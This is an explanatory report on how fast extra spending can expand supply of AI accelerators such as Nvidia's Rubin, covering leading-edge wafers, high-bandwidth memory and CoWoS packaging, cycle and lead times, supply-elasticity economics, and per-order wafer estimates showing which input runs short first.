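# How fast extra money can expand the supply of leading-edge chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

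## What an AI chip is made of and how it is made

An AI accelerator is a chip package used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Although people usually call an accelerator a chip, a large one contains around a hundred dies, which are pieces of silicon that manufacturers cut from bigger discs. A few of these dies do the arithmetic, and the rest are memory, which holds the model's numbers and supplies them to the arithmetic dies. The two kinds come from different factories, and a further step joins them into one package. In 2026 buyers want more accelerators than manufacturers can supply. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes acute shortages in the 3-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which AI chips moved to between late 2025 and 2026.

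Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no chip factories, so other companies make them. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes processor dies to its customers' designs and also does much of the final joining. SK Hynix, in South Korea, makes memory dies and stacks them. Samsung, also South Korean, makes the same kind of memory and manufactures processors under contract. Micron is the American maker of that memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

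An Nvidia vice-president announced on 1 December 2026 that more than 1,000 racks of Rubin, the company's current data-centre GPU, were shipping each month (Park Ji-eun, 2026, in the Korean outlet iNews24). At 72 GPUs to a rack, that is more than 72,000 GPUs a month.

### The processor dies

Each Rubin processor die starts as part of a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. In a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, machines build transistors on the wafer's surface and then add the wiring that connects them, one patterned layer at a time. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated describes the cycle of steps that builds up these layers. One machine deposits a thin film of metal, silicon or oxide over the whole wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive lacquer. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a master plate called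 a mask. A developing bath then washes away part of the resist, uncovering the film where the design doesn't need it. Etching removes the uncovered film, another step strips off the remaining resist, instruments check the result, and the cycle repeats. Some layers also need heating in a furnace, or a beam that implants other atoms in the silicon, and the order of steps varies.

The loop runs many times. A design on TSMC's 5 nm process needs about 81 masks, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*. Manufacturing can involve as many as 1,400 separate process steps, according to Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 article from the US chip industry's trade association.

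Most of the exposures use deep ultraviolet light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about one-fourteenth as long. Only ASML builds EUV machines. The first version of TSMC's 3 nm process had about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number at 5 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *N3 technology nodes*. A wafer with more EUV layers spends more time in ASML's machines, so TSMC needs more machines to make the same number of wafers.

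"3 nm" is the name of a process node, meaning one generation of manufacturing recipe. It is not a measurement of anything on the chip, although ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says the node refers to the size of the transistors. If 5 nm and 3 nm were real lengths, the move from one to the other would fit about 2.8 times as many transistors in the same area (five-thirds, squared). The actual gain was only 1.6 times for logic and under 1.3 times for on-chip memory, according to TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*. The gain is smaller still between TSMC's 2 nm node, N2, and the one after it, A14, which reads as 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm. Real lengths would double the density, but TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts the gain at close to 20 per cent.

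A node name also covers several related manufacturing processes. Rubin uses one called N3P, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. TSMC already sells 2 nm wafers, but they brought in only 3 per cent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30 per cent for 3 nm.

Every Rubin package needs two processor dies, each around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. That is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Nvidia joins two dies with a fast link instead of making one die twice the size. Only a few dozen 800-square-millimetre dies fit on a wafer.

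When the last layer is done, fine probes touch the contact pads on every die and test its circuits, and a database records which dies passed. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies, and the manufacturer throws away the failed ones before anyone spends money on packaging them. The good ones can be stored in what the industry calls a die bank.

### The memory stacks

A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time if its data had to come from ordinary memory modules across a circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this delay by sitting right next to the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that HBM can occupy only two of the processor's four edges, because the other two carry connections that leave the package. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips vertically to fit more into the limited space.

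Each layer of a stack is a die of DRAM, the same basic technology as a computer's working memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make these dies in their own fabs, on their own wafers, with the same loop of depositing, printing and etching. They print mostly with deep ultraviolet light and use EUV selectively, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter*. Unlike ordinary DRAM dies, HBM dies have vertical wires running through the silicon, which Applied Materials' *HBM* calls through-silicon vias. These wires carry power and signals from each layer to the one above, but they take up room. SemiAnalysis gives a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3, an earlier generation, and 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory, so a wafer of HBM dies stores far less than a wafer of plain DRAM.

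The memory maker thins the dies, bonds them into a stack and tests it. The bottom die, called the base die, is a logic chip that manages traffic between the stack and the processor. TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples* reported that SK Hynix has TSMC make the base die for HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, so SK Hynix's HBM4 supply depends partly on a processor fab.

Nvidia says Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of memory in stacks 12 dies high, and each package carries eight stacks. That makes 36 gigabytes per stack and 3 gigabytes (24 gigabits) per die, one of the two die sizes that Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* lists for HBM4. One accelerator therefore contains 96 DRAM dies and eight base dies, along with its two processor dies. At 72,000 accelerators a month, memory makers have to deliver 576,000 finished stacks, or nearly seven million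 good DRAM dies, for this one product. The two processor dies hold 336 billion transistors. The memory holds about 2.5 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, or roughly one for each bit stored.

### Joining the parts

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data terminals, twice as many as the previous generation. Eight stacks need more than 16,000 connections to the processor, all within a few centimetres. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that fine and close together, so the processor and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer that connects them with wiring much more like a chip's.

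TSMC's method for this is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC first sets the processor dies and the HBM stacks side by side on the interposer while the interposer is still part of a wafer. It then cuts the wafer into units and mounts each one on a substrate, a stiffer base that spreads the tiny contacts far enough apart to connect to a circuit board. Rubin uses CoWoS-L, one of several variants, according to the hardware site WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. Other companies make the substrates, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with two of them, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to support additional capacity.

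The last step is final test. A fault costs the most at this stage, because a package that fails can waste two good processor dies and eight good memory stacks. Packages that pass go to companies that build them into servers and racks.

### Months to make a chip, years to build a factory

Cycle time is the time one wafer or package takes to pass through a running factory. For an advanced processor wafer it is about four months, and several independent figures are consistent with this. An academic specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* (2017) said a fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average. At that rate, a wafer with 81 masks takes 81 to 122 days. Yinug gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical figure at 2 nm.

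EmbeddedRelated points out that wafers spend most of that time waiting in front of machines. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, says it can cut the 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent batches. It does not plan mass production until 2027, so those speeds are unproven at volume, but the 15-day figure suggests how little time processing might take without queues. An existing fab could shorten its queues immediately by starting fewer wafers, but its expensive machines would then stand idle some of the time and output would fall, which would make a shortage worse.

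TSMC started volume production at 3 nm in the second half of 2022, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors to expect revenue from it only in the first quarter of 2023 because the wafers took so long to make (quoted in SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into*).

Figures for the other two stages are rougher. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki assumes five months for memory from wafer start to packaged chip, and possibly longer for HBM. A forum post is weak evidence, but the estimate is plausible for a product that must go through full fab processing and then careful stacking. For assembly and test, Yinug allows up to six weeks and ECIA four to eight. Both figures are for chips in general, and CoWoS is more complex than ordinary packaging, so the upper end of that range is the safer guess.

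Processor and memory production overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of the two. If packaging and test take six weeks, an accelerator that passed its final test on 1 December 2026 would have entered packaging around 20 October. Its processor wafer would have started in late June and its memory wafers around 20 May. The process therefore takes more than six months from first wafer to finished accelerator, assuming every factory is already built, equipped and staffed.

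Restarting production of a chip takes longer. In April 2025 the US government banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market. Nvidia cancelled the capacity it had booked at TSMC, and TSMC gave that capacity to other customers. When the ban looked likely to lift that July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that making new H20s from scratch could take nine months, according to The Standard's *Nvidias China restart faces production obstacles*. Since the factories had made the H20 before, the extra two or three months presumably reflect the wait for capacity.

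A long cycle time delays the first chip but does not limit how many come out each month afterwards. SEMI, the trade association of chip-equipment makers, gives the example of a very large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month with a four-month cycle time. Once the line is full, the fab holds 400,000 unfinished wafers and completes 100,000 every month.

Raising that monthly number beyond what the machines can handle takes new capacity. The lead time for new capacity is the period from the decision to spend until output arrives in volume. Lead time is easy to confuse with cycle time. Yinug calls the 26 weeks it takes to make a chip a lead time, but EmbeddedRelated objects that this is a cycle time, since an order can wait a long while before anyone starts a wafer for it. The lead time for a factory is much longer than the cycle time for a chip. Wei told investors in 2026 that building a fab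 takes two to three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A new node takes longer still. Wei said in July 2026 that there are "no shortcuts", and TSMC put the time to develop a node, build the capacity and ramp it up at five to seven years.

An accelerator that will ship in the next few months is therefore already in a factory as half-finished silicon. A higher bid may change who receives it, but can do little to increase how many ship in that time. After that, existing lines may have some spare capacity that more money could bring into use, and new fabs start producing years later. If someone offers more money today, how many more accelerators will exist in one, two, three and five years?

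## Defining supply elasticity and the delay it depends on

The standard measure of how output responds to price is the elasticity of supply: the percentage change in the quantity supplied, divided by the percentage change in price. At an elasticity of 1, a 10 per cent higher price brings out 10 per cent more units. At zero it brings out none. The response takes time, so the ratio also needs a horizon, h, which is the time allowed for it:

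E(h) = (percentage change in units supplied by time h) ÷ (percentage change in price)

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on 2 million accelerators, at $50,000 each. They raise their spending by 50 per cent, and a year later manufacturers are delivering 10 per cent more units. The average price has therefore risen by about 36 per cent, to about $68,200 ($150 billion ÷ 2.2 million), and the one-year elasticity is 10 ÷ 36, or about 0.28. Of the extra $50 billion, $10 billion would have bought the 200,000 extra accelerators at the old price, and the other $40 billion went on higher prices.

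The same 50 per cent rise in spending gives very different results at other elasticities:

| Elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.28 | 36% | 10% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 8% | 39% |

An elasticity of 0.28 after one year is compatible with almost zero after one month and 2 after six years, so quoting 0.28 without the time period is almost no help in estimating supply in 2031. The ratio also assumes that the product stays the same. If a new accelerator costs 30 per cent more and does twice the work, its higher price does not indicate scarcity.

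### Buyers' money and factory money

"More money for chips" can mean that buyers spend more on accelerators or that manufacturers increase capital spending on buildings and machines. Buyers can quickly raise their spending without increasing the number of chips produced. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Semiconductor Upcycle Is Being Driven by Memory Pricing, Not Unit Growth* (2026) describes chip revenue growing more through higher prices than through larger shipments.

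The Taiwanese memory maker Nanya is an extreme case. Its revenue rose by about 80 per cent in one quarter while its shipments stayed flat and its factories ran full, according to the analyst Claus Aasholm, quoted in Electropages' *The Memory Market Isn't Correcting*. Aasholm takes such figures as a sign that price elasticity has disappeared. But making a memory chip probably takes longer than a quarter, so full factories could hardly have shipped much more at any price. The figures are therefore good evidence of how supply responds within three months, but poor evidence of how it responds over three years.

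Capital spending adds capacity after a delay. Higher chip prices increase capital spending only if manufacturers invest the proceeds, and they may pay them out to shareholders instead. If every chipmaker orders machines at once, some of the extra spending goes to higher machine prices rather than more machines. A forecast therefore needs to estimate how much of the buyers' extra money is spent on factories and how much monthly output each extra billion of factory spending adds.

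### The baseline

Extra units are those beyond the baseline, which is the output that plans already funded would have produced anyway. For example, a manufacturer might make 100,000 units a month and have already paid for an expansion to 140,000 in two years. If it then receives new money and makes 150,000 a month two years later, its output has risen by 50 per cent, but the new money added only 10,000 units a month, or 7 per cent over the baseline.

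Investment announcements make it easy to mistake planned spending for new supply. Micron plans to spend $200 billion on expansion in the United States over more than 20 years, according to the cloud provider OpenMetal. OpenMetal also reports a much smaller short-run change, with Micron raising its capital spending estimate for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion. The $200 billion total is a hundred times that $2 billion increase, and it includes fabs that Micron had already planned. Micron's Idaho fab, for example, is due to start producing DRAM in fiscal 2027, so it belongs in the baseline for any money offered now.

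Money can also bring a planned fab forward. If the fab opens in 2028 instead of 2029, the gain is one year of its output, and production after that is the same as in the baseline.

The memory boom of 2017 shows how much the baseline matters. DRAM cost 47 per cent more per gigabit in January 2018 than a year earlier, while the volume of bits shipped grew by an average of 13 per cent, according to Design & Reuse's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?*. Dividing the growth in bits by the rise in price gives an elasticity of 0.28. But memory makers can add bits without new factories by moving to a newer process that fits more on each wafer, as SemiAnalysis explains, and they do so in ordinary years too. If bits would have grown by 8 per cent anyway, the elasticity falls to about 0.1, and if they would have grown by the full 13 per cent, it is zero.

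Elasticity also depends on which product is counted. HBM is made on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). A manufacturer that switches a line to HBM increases HBM supply but reduces the supply of ordinary memory. HBM supply can therefore be more elastic than memory supply as a whole.

### Time to build

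The economic idea behind the delay has a name, "time to build", from Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*. They were trying to explain business cycles in the post-war United States, and a central assumption of their model was that new productive capital takes more than one period to construct. In its simplest form, the idea is a piece of bookkeeping:

capacity next period = capacity now − capacity retired + projects started J periods ago

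J is the construction time. However much a firm spends today, next period's capacity depends on what it started in the past.

Suppose that accelerator prices rise by 36 per cent and stay there because demand keeps growing. Each year manufacturers respond by starting enough new capacity to add 15 per cent to baseline output, and each project takes three years. If existing lines have no slack, output does not rise for the first three years, so the elasticity is zero. By the end of year four output is 15 per cent above the baseline, which gives an elasticity of 0.42. By the end of year five it is 30 per cent above, and the elasticity is 0.83. The elasticity differs only because it is measured at different dates, since manufacturers respond in the same way every year. They may start far less capacity if they expect the boom to be over before it is ready.

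Altug's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) was an early challenge to Kydland and Prescott's theory of business cycles. It estimated a very similar model by a different statistical method and reached conflicting results. The model left much of the variation in investment in both structures and equipment unexplained. This is a problem for the theory as an account of recessions, but it doesn't change the fact that a fab takes years to build.

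Estimates of the delay vary, probably in part because they differ on whether to include choosing a site, getting permits and the slow climb to full output. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives three to five years for a new fab, and Wei's figure for TSMC was two to three years.

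### What economists have measured

To measure supply elasticity, economists look for an event that changes demand but not producers' costs. Observed prices and quantities are not enough on their own, because costs may have changed too. If a factory learns to make more good chips per wafer, for example, output rises and price falls, so the ratio of the percentage change in output to the percentage change in price is negative.

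Goolsbee (1997; journal version 1998), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, studied tax breaks that increased firms' demand for equipment. A 10 per cent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 per cent, and the effect lasted several years. It was largest for goods with long order backlogs and little competition from imports, which describes chipmaking machines fairly well. The estimated short-run supply elasticity was about 1, in data that a Federal Reserve Board summary dates to 1962–1988. In the table above, an elasticity of 1 means that roughly half of any extra spending goes to higher prices.

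Later work has weakened that result. Whelan's *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) argues that the tax changes coincided with changes in equipment makers' costs, and finds no link between incentives and prices after controlling for those costs. *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (House, Mocanu and Shapiro, 2017) reproduces Goolsbee's finding with the original data, but finds a smaller price effect with revised figures and more years. It concludes that supply is substantially more elastic than the older data suggest.

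Part of their explanation does not apply to accelerators. They estimate that a subsidy worth one percentage point raised American purchases of equipment by about 2 per cent but American production by only about 1 per cent, with imports filling much of the gap. Imports cannot increase the world's total supply of leading-edge wafers.

*Convex Supply Curves* (Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) finds that supply in US industries is less elastic when factories are fuller. It uses three separate sources of demand shocks, including foreign growth and exchange rates, to estimate the inverse of the elasticity, which is the percentage rise in price that goes with 1 per cent more output. This was close to zero in industries with plenty of idle capacity, about 0.3 at the median and between 0.45 and 0.61 in the fullest industries. These figures imply elasticities of about 3.3 at the median and 1.6 to 2.2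 in the fullest industries. After a demand shock of the same size, the fullest industries raised output half as much as those with the most idle capacity.

Even 1.6 is probably too high for accelerators in the short run. Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar's figures are averages over whole industries, where some plants have spare capacity while others are full. In their model, a plant that has reached its limit does not respond to extra demand. When one company makes most of the world's supply and its lines are full, few plants have spare capacity to raise the average.

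In a 1998 trade case, the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Static Random Access Memory* put the American supply elasticity of SRAM, a fast type of memory chip, at between 5 and 10. This was the commission staff's judgement, not a statistical estimate. The figure is high mostly because American producers had spare capacity and could switch their fabs between SRAM and other chips. They were using only 67 per cent of their SRAM wafer capacity in 1997, so they could have started 50 per cent more wafers without building anything.

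SemiAnalysis says memory-fab utilisation ranges from about 50 per cent in a bad downturn to 95 per cent in a boom. A maker at 50 per cent can double its wafer starts, but at 95 per cent it can add only about 5 per cent. Supply Chain Connect's *Memory Chip Shortage Drives Up Electronics Prices* reported that TrendForce, a market research firm, expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. If makers responded to that price rise with 5 per cent more wafers, the elasticity would be less than 0.06.

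Zulehner's *Testing Dynamic Oligopolistic Interaction* estimated demand and pricing for five generations of DRAM and found that firms consider how their output today will affect their rivals' output later. A textbook supply curve assumes that sellers take the market price as given, which poorly describes the three HBM makers, or advanced packaging, where *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts TSMC's share at roughly 90 per cent. For such companies, an elasticity describes how they chose to respond on one occasion, and they may choose differently next time.

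There appears to be no published estimate of supply elasticity for leading-edge chips. GATE calls the supply of computing power highly inelastic, but it assumes the degree of inelasticity rather than estimating it. In its equations, the cost of adding hardware rises with the speed of expansion, with an exponent greater than 2. Differentiating that cost function shows that when expansion is very fast relative to the existing stock, the elasticity approaches 1 ÷ (exponent − 1). An exponent of 2 gives an elasticity of 1, and an exponent of 4 gives one-third.

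GATE's hardware equation also has no construction delay, so a buyer who pays a high enough price gets the hardware immediately. If factories take time to build, a buyer can't get output from one that nobody has started, whatever the price. Either assumption can produce a low elasticity in the first year, but a very large sum could overcome it only if there is no construction delay.

### The scarcest part sets the total

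An accelerator needs its parts in fixed proportions. A Rubin package takes two processor dies, eight HBM stacks and one place on a packaging line, and a ninth stack cannot replace a missing die. Output is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic ÷ logic per accelerator), (HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator), (packaging ÷ packaging per accelerator)

Suppose each accelerator needs two processor dies, eight HBM stacks and one package, and the industry can supply 160,000 good dies, 576,000 good stacks and 90,000 packages a month. The dies are enough for 80,000 accelerators, the stacks for 72,000 and the packages for 90,000, so the industry can make 72,000 a month. Spending more on packaging would not increase output. A 20 per cent increase in HBM would supply 86,400 accelerators, but there are only enough dies for 80,000, so output would rise by about 11 per cent.

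The rule applies separately at each date, and the scarcest part can change from one year to the next. Inventories can relax it temporarily, because a manufacturer can store surplus dies until more memory arrives. Designers can also put fewer memory stacks in each package, although this produces a different accelerator.

If all three parts are at their limits and each supplier charges whatever price balances supply and demand, the elasticities combine in a simple way. To get 1 per cent more accelerators, buyers must raise the price of each part by 1 ÷ (its elasticity) per cent. The accelerator's cost rises by the average of those increases, weighted by each part's share of the cost:

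1 ÷ E = (logic share ÷ logic elasticity) + (HBM share ÷ HBM elasticity) + (packaging share ÷ packaging elasticity)

With invented shares of 40, 40 and 20 per cent and elasticities of 1, 0.25 and 2, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 2.1, so E is 0.48. A plain weighted average would give 0.9. The least elastic part has the largest effect on E, and if its elasticity is zero, so is the accelerator's.

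### When the price does not clear the market

These calculations all use price as the measure of scarcity. So does Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar's model, in which a firm that reaches capacity raises its price until demand falls to match its output. A supplier can instead keep its price lower and decide how much each customer gets. Under this practice, called allocation, some buyers cannot get as much as they are willing to pay for.

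*Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) describes cloud customers who must request a quota, may find no capacity available after the vendor grants the quota, and may see other customers get preference.

Suppose a chipmaker can ship 100 units a year and has orders for 140. It raises its price by 5 per cent, and in the same year a fab it ordered three years earlier opens, lifting shipments to 110. Shipments rose 10 per cent, so the measured elasticity is 2. This overstates how much supply responds to price, because the fab would have opened without the price rise. The next year the chipmaker raises its price by 30 per cent, closer to what buyers would have paid all along, but it has no new capacity to add, so the measured elasticity is zero. When suppliers ration output among customers instead of raising prices until demand matches supply, the size of the order backlog and the length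 of the wait are better signs of scarcity than the price.

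## How many wafers, memory stacks and packages an order needs

At the rate Nvidia announced in December 2026, an order for one million Rubin accelerators would take about 14 months to ship. The order needs 2 million working processor dies, 8 million HBM stacks (96 million DRAM dies and 8 million base dies) and 1 million packages. An early report, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors*, also lists a separate 5 nm input/output die in the package. That die would not use 3 nm wafers, so the counts below exclude it.

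Converting parts into wafers takes two numbers for each part: how many fit on a 300 mm disc, and what share of them work.

### Processor wafers

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres, enough for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres if they could fill it completely. Rectangles cannot fill a circle, so the usual approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

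Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For an 800-square-millimetre die the result is 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65.

Manufacturers also leave a narrow rim of the wafer unused. The research institute Epoch AI assumes a 3 mm rim in its *Methodology* for estimating how many chip components AI companies consume, which lowers the result to 62 dies per wafer. Drawing 25 × 32 mm rectangles inside the rim gives 62 to 67, depending on how the grid is centred, so the approximation works well for dies of this size.

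Not all 65 will work. Epoch AI gives yields of 50 to 85 per cent for advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. At 60 per cent, a wafer provides 39 good dies, or enough for 19 Rubins. Packaging then ruins a few more, although TSMC's CoWoS yields are now above 98 per cent, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. With two dies per accelerator, the order needs:

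1,000,000 ÷ (65 ÷ 2 × 0.60 × 0.98) ≈ 52,000 wafers

Die yields of 85 and 50 per cent would change that to 37,000 and 63,000.

One published estimate is three times as high. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) calculate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article, that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubins if smartphone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 3 nm wafers for 2026. That is only 6.4 Rubins per wafer, or 156,000 wafers for a million. If the estimate covered only Rubin's own dies, four out of five would have to be faulty, which is far outside Epoch AI's range. It more likely includes other chips in a Rubin rack. According to the article, Nvidia's Vera processors, its network switches and some of the chips for optical links also use 3 nm wafers. If the estimate does include them, 52,000 wafers are enough for a million accelerators, but complete systems need closer to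 156,000.

### Memory wafers

Epoch AI uses a footprint of 11 × 11 mm for an HBM stack. If each DRAM die fills that footprint, its area is 121 mm² and about 524 fit on a wafer. HBM4 dies may be larger. At the density SK Hynix reached with HBM3, a 24-gigabit die would take up 150 mm² and only 417 would fit.

Memory makers do not publish the share of DRAM dies that end up in working stacks. If we assume 60 per cent, and the same 2 per cent loss in packaging, the order needs about 312,000 DRAM wafers, six times the number of processor wafers. It needs 234,000 if the share is 80 per cent, and 392,000 if the share is 60 per cent but the dies are the larger size.

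The base dies need roughly another 16,000 logic wafers, before allowing for defects. These wafers do not come from TSMC's 3 nm lines, but making them can still take capacity from other chips. Samsung makes its own base dies on a 4 nm process, and in August 2026 they took up an estimated 50 to 60 per cent of its 4 nm capacity, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026).

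Counting bits avoids having to guess die size and yield. Chiam and colleagues say that 27.69 billion gigabits is nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand in 2026, so the total is about 35 billion gigabits. A Rubin holds 2,304 gigabits (288 gigabytes × 8). The total would therefore be enough for about 15 million Rubins, and an order for one million would take about a fifteenth of it.

The two methods roughly agree. At 524 dies per wafer and 60 per cent yield, 35 billion gigabits would take about 386,000 wafers a month. Kwon Dong-jun (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper ETNews that Micron had HBM capacity of 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and expects about 100,000 by the end of 2026. The midpoint between those two levels is about 72,000. Micron earned 18 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. If its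 share of wafers is similar, the three makers together run about 400,000 a month. With such rough inputs, the close match is probably partly luck, but it makes a large error in the die count less likely.

### Packaging wafers

The industry measures interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². Rubin has a 4-reticle design, compared with 3.3 for Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, according to Notebookcheck.

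The dies-per-wafer approximation is no longer accurate at these sizes. The table compares it with a direct count of the squares that fit on a regular grid inside a 3 mm rim.

| Interposer | Area (mm²) | Approximation | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 reticles (first CoWoS, 2016) | 1,287 | 36 | 40 |
| 3.3 reticles (Blackwell) | 2,831 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 reticles (Rubin) | 3,432 | 9 | 12 |
| 9.5 reticles (planned for 2027) | 8,151 | 1 | 5 |
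| 14 reticles (planned for 2029) | 12,012 | below 0 | 2 |

The 2016 size comes from TechPowerUp, the 2027 plan from TrendForce (2025) and the 14-reticle plan from Tom's Hardware. The approximation assumes the waste is a thin band around the wafer's edge. A 14-reticle interposer is about 110 mm across, more than a third of the wafer's diameter, so that band would cover the entire wafer.

Epoch AI therefore places the processor dies and HBM stacks next to each other, estimates the interposer's dimensions and works out how many interposers fit on a wafer. Shifting alternate rows could fit 14 Rubins on a wafer instead of 12, while wider gaps for cutting could reduce the number to 10. At 12 per wafer and 98 per cent yield, one million Rubins need about 85,000 packaging wafers, with a range of 73,000 to 102,000. A million Blackwells need about 64,000.

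Capacity in wafers per month can therefore grow much faster than the number of accelerators. TSMC forecasts that CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Suppose capacity rises from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, all for Blackwell, to 130,000 a year later, all for Rubin. Wafers rise by 86 per cent, but packages rise by only 39 per cent, from about 1.1 million a month to 1.5 million. Computing power grows faster than the number of packages, because each Rubin does more work. Its memory bandwidth, for example, is 2.8 times Blackwell's, according to NVIDIA.

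The packaging count can be checked against a forecast from the bank UBS, which expected Nvidia to need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*. At 12 to 16 packages per wafer, that is 8 to 10.6 million accelerators. If each had 288 gigabytes of memory, they would use 52 to 70 per cent of the year's HBM. Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69 per cent by value, which is consistent only with figures near the top of that range.

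### Which input runs out first

TSMC's 3 nm capacity could reach 180,000 wafers a month early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). TrendForce also reports an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC in 2026. Dividing these capacities by the needs above shows how many Rubins each input could support if nothing else used it:

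| Input | Needed for one million Rubins | Estimated supply per month | Rubins per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 52,000 | 180,000 | 3.4 million |
| HBM, including packaging losses | 2.35 billion gigabits | 2.9 billion gigabits | 1.2 million |
| CoWoS wafers at TSMC | 85,000 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.4–1.6 million |

Actual Rubin output is far lower, because Blackwell and other companies' accelerators use the same memory and packaging. On these figures, HBM runs out first and packaging second, while plenty of logic capacity remains.

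The gap between memory and packaging is smaller than the uncertainty in either. The HBM figure is an average for 2026, so the rate at the end of the year is probably higher. Estimates of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 vary widely. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, gives a target of 125,000. The investment bank Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026). At 90,000, packaging would support just under 1.1 million Rubins a month and would run out before memory. Outside packaging firms could add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers, according to TrendForce, which would lift the total to 2 million or more Rubins a month.

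The figure for 3 nm capacity comes from unnamed sources in the Taiwanese press, but estimates of past output agree fairly well. Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer and got 400,000 3 nm wafers for the last quarter of 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. The bigger uncertainty is how many of those wafers can go to accelerators. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips of all kinds to take just under 60 per cent of 3 nm output in 2026, with most of the rest going to smartphones and PCs. Sixty per cent of 180,000 wafers would make about 2 million Rubins a month at 19 per wafer, still more than the memory supply could support. At Chiam and colleagues' ratio of 6.4 per wafer, it would make only 700,000, and logic would run out before memory.

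The scarcest input therefore depends on what the buyer orders. For accelerators alone, it is probably memory. For complete Rubin systems, which need several other 3 nm chips, it may well be logic. Chiam and colleagues rank 3 nm wafers among the biggest constraints and say the packaging shortage is easing. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's capacity for all three was short in September 2026, but that doesn't show which input is scarcest. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of 3 nm wafers it expects to have, so all of its lines can be full even if only one of them limits output.

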